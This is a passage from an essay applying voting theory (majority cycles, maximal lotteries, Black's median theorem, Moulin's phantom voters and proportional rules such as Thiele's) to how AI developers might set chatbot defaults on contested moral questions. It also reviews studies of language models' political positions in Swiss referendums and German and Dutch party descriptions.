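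Such majority cycles need not be common when there are few options. If three people each rank three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or under 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which people's rankings are partly random. As the number of candidate answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100%, and the probability that one answer beats all the others approaches zero. Real opinions have more structure, and options that lie on a line, such as A, B and C, produce no cycles if each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. But a chatbot can word an answer in very many ways, so cycles are a bigger worry for training than for a public vote on three or four drafted defaults. They are a particular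 problem for a reward model, because it gives each answer a score, and no set of scores can represent a cycle.

A maximal lottery deals with cycles by randomising. It can be defined by a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option wins the head-to-head vote collects the margin of victory from the other. The maximal lottery is the mixture of options that no opponent can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best play is to name it every time, so in the original example the chatbot would always give B. In the cycle of three equal groups, each option is chosen with probability one third.

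The options get different shares when the margins between them differ. Conitzer and colleagues describe a case with 23 voters in which the first option beats the second by 1 vote, the second beats the third by 3, and the third beats the first by 7. Each option's weight equals the margin between the other two, so the weights are 3, 7 and 1, which give shares of about 27%, 64% and 9%. The second option gets the largest share because its only defeat is by a single vote.

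The maximal lottery is therefore majoritarian, despite its name. Unlike the lottery rule, it gives A and C no conversations in the original example. No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also give each group its proportional share.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which language models play this game. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring either one separately. The chatbot then plays against another model, often a version of itself, and training rewards it for answers that people would prefer to its opponent's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, proves that the ideal end point is the maximal lottery.

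The researchers also tested the method on Gemma 2, a small Google model, by having it name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population in which two people in five preferred red, then green, then blue, and three in five preferred blue, then red, then green. Standard training produced a model that almost always answered red, the Borda winner, while the game-based method produced one that almost always answered blue, the majority's first choice. When the researchers removed green from the options, standard training also led to blue, so including a colour that nobody put first had changed the result. With cyclic preferences, the game-based model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard one settled on green for no good reason.

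The experiment reproduces the theory in a real language model, though one-word answers from imaginary voters are very different from advice to a grieving family. Red may not have been the wrong answer, since nobody in that population ranks it last, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a majority's favourite ought to win. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, also treats agreement with majorities as a basic requirement. When the reward model is a simple weighted sum of an answer's features, standard training can fail this requirement and can even rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. Micha describes a rule based on Copeland's that avoids both failures.

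The maximal lottery has its own weakness with near-copies. Adding an exact duplicate of an answer doesn't disturb it, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a very slightly different paraphrase can.

### Does majority rule ignore how much people care?

Majority rule counts equally the votes of a person who would be badly hurt by a moral note and a person who would barely notice it. It can therefore sacrifice a few people's serious interests to many people's mild ones. This objection has force, and it might seem to favour the Borda rule, which takes some account of where each option stands in people's rankings.

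Theorists suppose that each person gets some benefit from each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer's welfare is its average benefit across everyone. The developer sees only people's choices between pairs of answers. Those choices are noisy, but the bigger the gap in benefit, the more reliably a person picks the better answer. The parameter η (eta), which is unrelated to β, the strength of training, measures this reliability. At η = 1, a person facing the largest possible gap picks the better answer 73% of the time. At η = 10, a person picks it 99% of the time even when the gap is half that size. A rule's welfare loss is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the rule achieves, in the worst case. A loss of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

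Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

For large η, this bound is about η/2. The maximal lottery achieves it exactly, so no rule can do better by this measure. The Borda rule's worst-case loss is at least about η when η is large, and at most about η²/4. At η = 10, the worst-case loss is about 5 for the maximal lottery and somewhere between roughly 10 and 25 for Borda.

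Oddly, the loss grows as people more reliably pick the answer they prefer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) explains that how often people pick one answer over another shows how much better they like it, and this information is lost when they always pick the one they prefer.

An example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 9% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 91% get 0.02 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. At η = 10, the small group nearly always picks the special answer and the large group leans only slightly against it, so every head-to-head vote splits almost exactly 50–50. The special answer produces about five times the welfare of any other, but it can't be identified from the vote totals.

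The maximal lottery also performs better under the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its base model. With this penalty, its guarantee stays at about η/2, while the worst-case loss of standard training can grow exponentially with η. The reward model in standard training fits the most common comparisons, so it can rank two answers wrongly if evaluators rarely compared them. If the base model mostly produces those two answers, training pushes the chatbot towards the worse one.

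These are worst cases, and ordinary ones can be much milder. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the loss averaged 1.28, meaning that the group's own best mixture of coffees would have given it 28% more benefit. A method that could serve different groups differently cut the loss to 1.08. The optimal guarantee covers the average over the whole population, but a particular group can do worse.

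So the majoritarian has a good reply to the objection when the developer has only one comparison from each person. With more information, other rules may do better. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of voter is. A developer could also ask people how much they care, as Hitzig and colleagues did with their ratings from −10 to +10. But if those ratings decided the default, a person with a mild preference for A would have a reason to write +10, whereas nobody gains by exaggerating in a majority vote between two options.

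### What a margin can decide

Dasgupta and Maskin quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who observed that supporters of majority rule usually consider a majority both necessary and sufficient for passing a law. By that standard, B beats A with 60 votes and would also have won with 51.

Suppose a developer required two-thirds support, rather than a simple majority, to make a moral note the default, and used A otherwise. B's 60 votes would fall short, so the woman would hear no caution even though most people wanted one. If the fallback were B and removing the note took two-thirds, she would hear it. When neither option has two-thirds support, the choice of fallback determines the default.

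The margin could also determine whether there is a default at all. If neither A nor B has two-thirds support, the chatbot would ask the woman whether she wants only the legal facts or also the concerns that some people raise. This violates positive responsiveness, since 50–50 and 60–40 splits lead to the same result, but it lets the person with the most at stake decide. Asking seems reasonable for a 60–40 split on assisted dying, because the question is short and a wrong guess could hurt her. It would be absurd to ask users how long they want an answer to be.

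Thresholds also have a statistical justification. Consultations sample the public, and a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a 51–49 result doesn't show which side has the majority among the public. With a sample of 100, the margin is about ten points, so even a 60–40 result barely rules out an even split.

### When most people lose most of the votes

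The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that majority rule can disappoint a majority of voters. Suppose five people vote, for each of three subjects, on whether a chatbot should add a moral note by default.

| Voter | Assisted dying | Abortion | Embryo testing | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
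| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Every note passes, yet three of the five voters are each outvoted on two of the three subjects. A company that held separate votes on dozens of defaults could end up with a chatbot that most people thought was wrong on most of them.

A majoritarian can correctly answer that the results still match 9 of the 15 individual votes, and that no other set of defaults matches more. But the matches are badly distributed, with six of the nine going to voters 4 and 5.

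Voting on whole packages does not always solve this problem. Suppose each person prefers the package that agrees with more of their views. Having no notes then beats having all three by 3 to 2, and a note on assisted dying alone beats having none by 3 to 2. But having all three beats the note on assisted dying alone by 2 to 1, with two people indifferent. These three packages form a cycle, and none of the eight possible packages beats all the others.

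Large margins protect more dependably. For more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the subjects, over a quarter of all votes must be on losing sides. That can't happen if every default has at least three-quarters support. A developer could adopt that threshold and have the chatbot ask the user whenever support fell short, but with these five voters it would have to ask about all three subjects.

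## The case for the median position

A third option causes much less trouble for majority rule when the options lie on a line, as the three levels of moral caution do in the assisted-dying example. Option B, the brief note, beats both other options because the people in the middle of the hundred want it. Defenders of the median also argue that it keeps the default as close as possible to people's wishes overall, and that nobody can move the default closer to their own preference by lying about what they want.

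### Single-peaked preferences and Black's theorem

A person's preferences are single-peaked if they have a favorite point on the line and, of any two options on the same side of it, prefer the nearer one. They can prefer either of two options on opposite sides, as Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. So 15 of B's supporters can put A second while the other 10 put C second, but a supporter of A can't prefer C to B.

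In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. It wins for the same reason B does. Against any option to its left, it gets the votes of the median voter and of everyone further right, who prefer it because it is nearer to their own favourites. Together these voters are a majority. The same argument in reverse covers options to its right. With an even number of voters, the two in the middle may have different favourites that tie, but among the hundred both want B.

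A developer who relies on the theorem only needs to ask each person for their favourite option. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the 1948 paper, notes that the exact shape of people's preferences doesn't affect the result. The slides give numerical questions, such as the school-leaving age, as cases where single-peaked preferences arise naturally. Some AI defaults are similar, such as how long an answer should be and how many caveats it should include.

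The options on assisted dying may not fit on a single line. Suppose 20 of A's 40 supporters find a token moral note more irritating than open opposition, and so rank C above B. Now C beats B by 55 to 45, B still beats A by 60 to 40, and A still beats C by 55 to 45. A fifth of the people have swapped their second and third choices, and this is enough to create a cycle. Discussion might make such rankings rarer, perhaps because people who talk a question through come to order the options along the same line. In 2013 List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean reported evidence from deliberative opinion polls that fits the idea that discussion has this effect.

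### Why two parties move towards the middle

The median can also emerge without anyone calculating it. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling observed that competitors tend to crowd together, and he applied this to American politics in a passage that Miller quotes. He wrote that the Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had moved almost to the Republican position. They were unlikely to lose committed free traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans, and they could gain votes from people whose views lay between the two parties.

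Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, turned this into a model. Voters with single-peaked preferences are spread along a scale from 0 to 100, and two parties that care only about winning office start at 25 and 75. As the left party moves right, it keeps most of the voters to its left and wins over some of its rival's voters in the middle. The right party has the same incentive to move left. If most voters are near the centre, both parties end up close to 50, and neither can gain by moving away.

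Downs did not think parties always converge. In his model, voters at the extremes may stay at home if the parties become too alike. When voters cluster at both ends of the scale, a party that moves inwards loses more voters than it gains, so the parties move apart. Grofman (2004) argues in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence* that a careful reading of Downs gives a much more nuanced account than simple convergence.

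I see little reason to expect competition between chatbot makers to produce the median default, as competition between two parties does in Downs's model. Those parties converge because only the larger one governs. When a small share of the vote still wins seats, Downs expected parties to take positions near separate clusters of voters and stress their differences. An AI company is closer to this second case, since it can do well with a tenth of the market. The convergence argument is better suited to governments, though how close they actually come to the median citizen is a question for research on elections.

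### The smallest total distance

If A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and a person's loss is the distance between the default and their favourite, the hundred people's losses add up to the totals in the table.

| Default | 40 who want A | 25 who want B | 35 who want C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 | 70 | 95 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 35 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 25 | 0 | 105 |
| Lottery (expected) | 38 | 18.75 | 36.75 | 93.5 |

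B has the lowest total, as the median always does on this measure. A small step to the right of the median brings the default nearer to at most half of the people and takes it further from everybody else, so the total can't fall. The same is true of a step to the left.

The lottery does surprisingly badly for C's supporters. It gives them their favourite answer in 35% of conversations, but in 40% it gives them A, the answer furthest from what they want. Their total loss is 36.75, compared with 35 if the chatbot always adds the brief note. Someone who cares only about how far the answer is from that group's view therefore has no reason to prefer the lottery on the group's behalf, though someone who thinks every view should sometimes prevail still might.

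The result holds however far apart the options are, provided that each person's loss is proportional to distance. If C stood at 5 instead of 2, B would still have the lowest total. But suppose C's supporters think that one polite sentence is hardly better than silence, so each of them loses 1.9 under B instead of 1. B's total rises to 106.5 and A, at 95, becomes the better default, although B would still beat A by 60 to 40 in a vote. If large misses hurt disproportionately, so that losses grow with the square of the distance, the best point is the average of people's favourites, which moves towards a distant minority when the median would not. The median therefore gives no extra protection to people who find the default intolerable.

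### Why exaggerating doesn't help

Averages have a weakness too, because people can shift them by exaggerating. Suppose five people say how many sentences of moral caution they want, and their honest answers are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The average is 3 and the median is 2. If the person who wants 4 claims to want 9, the average rises to 4, which is what that person wants, while the median stays at 2. That person could move the median only by claiming to want fewer than 2, which would push it further from 4.

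Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for a favourite point, treat everybody alike, and never pick a point when another would suit some people better and nobody worse. He showed that if preferences are single-peaked and no one can ever gain by lying, such a rule must pick the median of the ballots, possibly after adding some fixed ballots, which later writers call phantom voters. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters.

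A developer can choose where to place the fixed ballots, and with five voters there can be four of them. Placing two at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. If the scale runs from 0 to 10, placing three at 0 and one at 10 lowers the result in the example to 1 sentence, because the chatbot adds a sentence only if at least four of the five people want that many or more. A company that thought chatbots should be slow to moralise could build in that presumption without giving anyone a reason to lie about their preference.

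Spreading the fixed ballots evenly, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, produces something close to proportionality. If two people want 0 sentences and three want 10, the ordinary median is 10, but the median with these fixed ballots is 6, which is 60% of the way from 0 to 10 and matches the 60% of people who want 10. The minority pulls the result towards itself in proportion to its size. However, everybody then gets six sentences, which nobody asked for, rather than each side getting its preferred length in a share of the conversations.

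Honest voting matters more for AI defaults than it might in a small committee, because a campaign group could tell thousands of members how to fill in an online consultation. Averaging ratings tempts people to exaggerate, and taking the median of their preferred positions removes that temptation. The median does not protect against people who vote from several accounts.

### When one line is not enough

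The theorems of Black and Moulin require opinions to lie along a single line, but real opinions usually vary along more than one dimension. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, analysed how 184 members of the Swiss parliament answered 67 policy questions. Even the best two-dimensional summary captured only 66.8% of the variation in their answers.

Suppose an answer on assisted dying can include sentences about moral objections and about palliative care. A third of people want neither, a third want six sentences on moral objections only, and a third want six on palliative care only. Everybody prefers answers closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a chart with the number of sentences about moral objections on one axis and the number about palliative care on the other.

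The obvious remedy, taking the median issue by issue, gives a default that two-thirds of people would vote to overturn. Two-thirds want no moral sentences and two-thirds want no palliative ones, so the chatbot includes neither. But the moral and palliative camps, who together make up two-thirds of people, would both prefer three sentences of each, which is about 4.2 units from their ideals instead of 6.

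The replacement, three sentences on each topic, can also be outvoted. It loses to three moral sentences alone, because the people who want neither topic side with the moral camp. The three moral sentences lose to a single sentence on palliative care, which loses in turn to three sentences on each topic. Each vote is two to one, with a different majority every time.

This is the normal situation in two or more dimensions. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a point is safe from defeat only if people's ideals balance around it almost perfectly, which roughly means that each person is paired with someone whose ideal lies in exactly the opposite direction. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that without such a balance the cycles generally include virtually every possible position. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then lead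 a majority, one step at a time, to almost any result, including, according to McKelvey, results that are worse for everybody than some alternative. A company that held a series of yes-or-no votes on its defaults would have that power, whether or not it meant to use it.

In practice the danger is probably smaller. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller define the yolk as the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters on either side. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to steer votes away from the centre, and they conclude that plausible sequences of votes will probably end in the central area. This gives a median area rather than a single median point, which may be good enough for a default whose exact wording matters little.

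Requiring a larger majority also helps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average person's favourite. Roughly, voters must be spread around a common centre, not split into separate camps. The assisted-dying example doesn't meet that condition, and two-thirds of people in it prefer three sentences of each kind to the average ideal of two of each.

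The issue-by-issue median still has some merits. It always exists, and *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis of rules that reward honesty to several dimensions, provided that what people want on one issue doesn't depend on the others. That condition can also fail. A person might accept a moral note only if information about palliative care comes with it, and separate questions would never reveal this. In the example, the total distance for one person from each camp is also slightly lower with no notes (12) than with three of each (about 12.7). On a line, the option that wins every vote also has the lowest total distance, but in two dimensions a developer may have to choose between the two.

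### A middle that few people want

Only 25 of the hundred people put B first, and in a more divided population the number could be far smaller. If 49 people want A, 49 want C, and 2 want B, then B is still the median and beats each rival by 51 to 49. But its total distance is 98, against 100 for either extreme, so it is hardly better on the measure that made it attractive. If the two people in the middle moved to A, the median would move to A too, and the 49 people who want C would get the answer they like least instead of a compromise.

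A defender of the median can argue that the alternatives are worse. Downs feared that a polarised country would either be ruled permanently by one extreme or alternate between two sets of policies, each repugnant to half of the people. A chatbot that adds one cautious sentence avoids both outcomes. I find this persuasive where people see the middle as a concession from both sides. But if they see it as a third view that almost nobody holds and that is imposed on everyone, the assumption of single-peaked preferences fails, and the proof that B would win no longer holds.

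### Whether the middle is neutral

The median of people's preferences is easily confused with the midpoint of the options. B is midway between A and C whatever people prefer, but if 60 of the hundred wanted no moral caution, the median would be A. If a company always chose the middle of three drafts, its choice would depend on which drafts it had written, since adding a more extreme draft at one end would shift the middle even if public opinion stayed the same.

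The median of the people isn't neutral either, because it depends on which people are counted. If 31 more supporters of C joined the hundred, 66 of the 131 would want C and the median would move from B to C, even though nobody had changed their mind. Choosing which countries to include, or choosing between paid evaluators and users, can have the same effect. The median voter in a slaveholding society might have favoured slavery.

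The same difficulty affects measuring whether a model is centrist. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that researchers often give to models, places respondents on an economic and a social axis, each centred on zero. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, point out that the questionnaire dates from 2001 and that its zero need not match average opinion in any society today.

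They gave it to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 variations in wording and format for each set-up. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left. Some of the smallest scored near zero, but this was weak evidence of moderation, because the researchers had arranged the tests so that answering randomly or always picking the first option would average out to zero. Instructing the models to answer as centrists hardly changed their answers.

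### Do models already sit near the middle?

Barmettler's Swiss study is a better test because it compares models with real voters as well as with a questionnaire. Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss citizens use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the models' answers with those of the members of parliament. The models clustered on the centre-left and generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens.

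Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official information on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked for a yes or a no. The study varied the language (German, French, Italian or Romansh) and the amount of detail. The main results come from the short German summary, which contains no arguments for or against. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of those questions, leaving eight models.

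The progressive lean largely disappeared on the referendums. The models tended to agree most with the recommendations of the centrist party Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the FDP, although part of the drop comes from replacing a four-point scale with yes-or-no answers. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it took in the referendums.

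Agreement with the popular result ranged from 60.4% for Grok 4.20 to 97.9% for GPT-5.4. If opinions can be arranged along a single line, the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question is also the median voter's, so these figures also measure how often each model agreed with the median voter. Grok's score is a weak match. It voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, and given its score, a model that always voted no would have matched between 54% and 67% of the results.

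The close votes are more informative, since matching a lopsided result shows only that a model isn't far from public opinion. In the 13 referendums won with 55% of the vote or less, GPT-5.4 and one other model matched 12 results. Four of the eight models matched seven or fewer, which is no better than chance.

Even the high scores may not come from moderate judgement, because the results could have been in the models' training data. To check, Barmettler compared referendums held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement. But the two models with figures for this comparison, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, had only eight later votes each, and agreement fell somewhat for both, so the check can't settle the matter for GPT-5.4. However, memory wouldn't explain why the models moved from the left-wing parties' recommendations towards the centre.

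A bias against change might explain why models look more centrist once proposals become concrete. Left-wing parties in Switzerland disproportionately recommend reforms, so a model that rejects more proposals will look more centrist even if it hasn't moved to the right. Grok and Mistral Large rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similarly high rates. The status quo is the median position only when the median voter prefers it. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half, so its apparent position also depended on the language of the question.

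Models also seem to pull the tone of political language towards the middle. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models short passages setting out German and Dutch parties' positions in the 2025 elections, then asked what each party thought. Panels of smaller AI models judged the answers. In the German test, the answers scored about 98% for impartiality, but they did worst on preserving the parties' rhetoric, which they tended to soften. The far-right AfD lost the most and the centre-left SPD the least. When the researchers hid the parties' names, the AfD's score improved more than any other party's, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to the name.

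The evidence for this flattening is still thin. The Dutch test showed a similar pattern only when the models answered in English, and at half the strength. No humans checked the AI judges' assessments, and the judges disagreed more about softening than about other kinds of bias. The researchers had also used a model to standardise the parties' statements, which intensified the language, so some of the softening may have brought it back towards the original wording.

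If the effect is real, no argument for the median justifies it. The median is a way to choose the chatbot's own default when people disagree about it. If the woman asks what her father's church teaches about assisted dying, and the church calls it a grave sin, an answer that mentions "some reservations" is inaccurate.

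## The case for proportional influence

Under the median rule, the brief note on assisted dying becomes the default. Neither the 40 people who wanted no moral caution nor the 35 who wanted strong discouragement get their first choice. Many of them may think the compromise is fair, but if the same 35 people lose on one default after another, they have reason to ask what purpose their votes serve. Defenders of proportional rules say that 35 people in a hundred should have about 35% of the influence.

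### Mill's argument about seats

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ideas that people call democracy. One is government of the whole people by the whole people, equally represented. The other, which Mill thought was the usual practice, is government of the whole people by a majority that has all the representatives. Mill wanted every section of opinion to have seats in Parliament, "not disproportionately, but proportionately".

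Mill also argued that winner-take-all elections can fail to give power even to the majority. If bare majorities elect the legislators and a bare majority of legislators passes a law, little more than a quarter of the voters may support it. The same could happen if an AI company asked five panels of 20 people about a moral note and adopted whatever most panels chose. If three panels backed the note by 11 to 9 and the other two rejected it unanimously, it would become the default with the support of 33 people out of 100.

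Some people replied that these losses even out, because an opinion that loses in one place wins in another. Mill accepted that this was roughly true at the time, but expected it to change once manual workers had the vote and formed the majority everywhere. A single AI default has only one constituency, so people who lose there can't make up for it by winning elsewhere.

Mill's remedy was a scheme devised by Thomas Hare. The quota is the number of voters divided by the number of seats, and any group of voters that size can elect a member, wherever in the country they live. Voters rank the candidates, and a vote that one candidate cannot use passes to the next name on the ballot.

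But Mill did not want minorities to have a share of the laws, and wrote that the minority "must of course be overruled" when Parliament votes. For assisted dying, Mill's argument supports giving the people who want strong discouragement 35 of the hundred seats on a panel that sets the default. They could argue their case, but the panel could still choose the brief note for every conversation. Giving them a share of the conversations needs a further argument.

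### From equal votes to equal influence

In his talk *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Dominik Peters (2024) reasons that if every voter has about the same influence, then groups of people with similar preferences have influence in proportion to their size.

Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence in this sense. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) gives the example of nine people, five of whom always vote together. The other four each have a vote, but their votes never affect the result. They get what they want only when the five want it too.

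Saunders then imagines a society in which three-quarters of the people care only about cost and a quarter care about beauty and the environment. They face four decisions on matters such as street cleaning and tree planting. Majority rule gives all four to the larger group. Tossing a coin each time gives each group two on average, which is too many for a quarter of the population. It seems fair for the larger group to get three decisions and the smaller group one.

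A majoritarian can object that sharing decisions means people get their way less often overall, and Saunders accepts that it does. If five people disagree with three over eight decisions, majority rule gives five people their way each time, for a total of 40 satisfied preferences, while a proportional split satisfies only 34. But under majority rule, all 40 satisfied preferences belong to the same five people. Saunders therefore defends proportional chances only where there is a persistent minority. Where majorities shift from question to question, majority rule is probably better.

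### Influence in proportion to stakes

Equal influence may be the wrong aim when a decision affects some people far more than others. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects how well their life goes, and strong feelings alone do not increase it. Under this principle, people should have equal votes when they have about the same stake. If only one person has a stake, that person should decide alone, which is how Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive individual rights from the same principle.

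The woman and her father have more at stake in the answer than a hundred strangers do, so the principle favours asking her what she wants to hear, or at least making the default easy to change. It also favours giving extra weight to terminally ill people and to disabled people who fear pressure to die, though the two groups may want opposite things from the chatbot.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule is still a majority vote, but it weights votes by stakes, so the option with the greater total benefit wins. Ranking options by total benefit cannot produce the cycles that can arise in ordinary majority voting.

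The rule is difficult to apply because the weights have to differ for each pair of options. A person may have a lot at stake in the choice between no caution and strong discouragement but almost nothing in the choice between no caution and a brief note. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that this way of weighting votes faces serious objections, and they defend a rival criterion. Even when power is proportional, the results are not, because the side with more weight still gets the whole default.

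### Groups that nobody has labelled

Parliaments can divide seats between parties because voters name a party. People who rate chatbot answers have no parties, and a developer who sorted them by religion or politics would be guessing which differences matter. Computer scientists avoid this guesswork with definitions of proportionality that cover every group of voters who agree.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) considers *n* voters choosing a committee with *k* seats, who can each approve of any number of candidates. A group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all approve of the same candidate is large enough to deserve a seat. A committee provides justified representation if every such group has at least one member who approves of somebody on the committee.

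Suppose nine people choose a panel of three to write a chatbot's defaults, so three voters are enough to deserve a seat. Six people approve of Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the other three approve only of Dev. If the most popular candidates win, Ana, Ben and Cleo take every seat, and a third of the voters have no one they approve of on the panel. Justified representation requires the panel to include Dev.

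A suitable panel always exists. One way to find it is to choose the candidate with the most approvals, set aside everyone who approves of that candidate, and repeat with the remaining voters until the panel has three members. Suppose three people who agree on a candidate approve of none of the three chosen. Their candidate had at least three approvals from the remaining voters at every stage, so each winner must have had at least three too. The three choices would then have set aside all nine voters, including these three people, which is a contradiction.

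This guarantees even a very large group only one seat. A rule that the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895 gives larger groups more. It counts a voter's first approved member as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and selects the committee with the highest total. Ana, Ben and Cleo score 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11. Replacing one of them with Dev gives 6 × (1 + 1/2) + 3 = 12, so Dev gets a seat.

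*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) extends the idea to a series of decisions. If 30% of voters agree every time, they should get their way on at least 30% of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number. If they agree on only half the decisions, the guarantee falls to 15% of all decisions.

"Getting their way" has weaker and stronger definitions. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, two of four voters share an acceptable option in each of eight rounds. They are half the voters, so they deserve half the decisions, or four. The weaker definition counts any decision that either of them approves of, so each might approve of only two. The stronger one requires at least one of them to approve of four.

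In an article with the same title as the talk, Peters argues that AI training needs rules of this kind. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, a majority vote on each prompt goes against emojis every time. A developer could instead treat the prompts as a series and track how often each rater has won, so that emojis should win on about 40% of the prompts. The developer would need to record who rated what, which is awkward because each person can rate only a few prompts. Experiments would also be needed to check whether the trained model keeps the proportions.

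### When there is only one answer to give

Parliamentary seats can be divided in proportion to votes, and a chatbot can use emojis in a proportional share of its answers. But a woman who asks it about her father gets only one answer. To make defaults proportional, a developer could choose among possible answers by lottery, let different groups settle different questions, or include several views in the same answer.

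### A lottery across conversations

Under the lottery rule, the chatbot would give the answer without moral caution in 40% of conversations and one of the other two answers in the rest. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, suggested electing legislatures in a similar way. Officials would draw one ballot at random in each district, and the candidate on it would win. The law of averages would make the chamber roughly proportional. A party with 5% support in each of a hundred districts would win between two and eight seats about 90% of the time. Likewise, in a thousand conversations about assisted dying, the chatbot would usually give the answer without moral caution between 370 and 430 times.

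Amar opposed lotteries for passing individual laws, because the losers could propose the same law again the next day and the results would be inconsistent. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a fixed period. The problem is smaller for a chatbot, because the answer it gives one user doesn't bind the next, and a person who dislikes an answer can ask for another without harming anybody else.

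Inconsistency is still a serious objection. The woman might get only the legal facts, while her brother asks the same question and is told that their father should reconsider. They would probably conclude that the chatbot was broken or biased. Saunders replies that majority rule can be inconsistent too, since voters may back lower taxes, more spending on schools and more spending on defence when the country can afford only two of the three. But majority rule at least gives the same answer to the same question. A developer could draw once for each user and keep the result. The woman would then get consistent answers, but her relatives might still get different ones.

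A lottery also changes what groups have reason to accept. Saunders points out that people may reasonably prefer a chance of getting everything to a compromise that achieves little, such as a budget too small for a project to work. Supporters of strong discouragement might likewise prefer a lottery to a compromise of one polite sentence. However, a group that could win outright has less reason to look for a middle position, and Saunders concedes that rewarding unreasonable demands would be a serious problem.

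The lottery is fair to the voters, but the user bears the result. The woman gains nothing from knowing that strangers are getting other answers in the right proportions. Saunders thinks the method suits disputes in which no option is terrible, and probably those with low stakes, such as friends choosing a restaurant. Emoji use fits that description much better than advice to a family facing a death.

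### A share of the questions

The chatbot can give everyone the same answer to each question and still give groups proportional influence, if different groups get their way on different questions. Suppose 60 people want a moral note on assisted dying, abortion, embryo testing, surrogacy and animal experiments, and 40 want no note on any of them. Under majority rule, the chatbot adds all five notes. Under Thiele's rule, it adds three. This rule maximizes a total in which each person's first win counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. Once the larger group has won three subjects and the smaller group one, giving the last subject to the larger group would add 60 × 1/4 = 15 to the total, while giving it to the smaller group would add 40 × 1/2 = 20.

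Saunders considered taking turns like this and rejected it as impractical, because the groups change and everyone would try to get their turn on an important question. Chandak and colleagues' rules deal with changing groups by using each voter's record of wins. But some of the rules need a lot of information in advance. Thiele's, for example, requires everyone's views on every question before the first decision. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén devised a rule in 1894 that can take questions one at a time. This suits a developer who cannot foresee what users will ask, but the rule's guarantee is weaker. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) seeks proportionality over many decisions from a single fixed rule for ranking options.

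Thiele's rule still counts every subject equally, so the 40 might win on surrogacy and animal experiments when they care mainly about abortion and assisted dying. A company could even satisfy them on paper by adding trivial questions to the list. Asking people to divide a fixed number of points between the subjects would reveal what matters to them, if they answered honestly.

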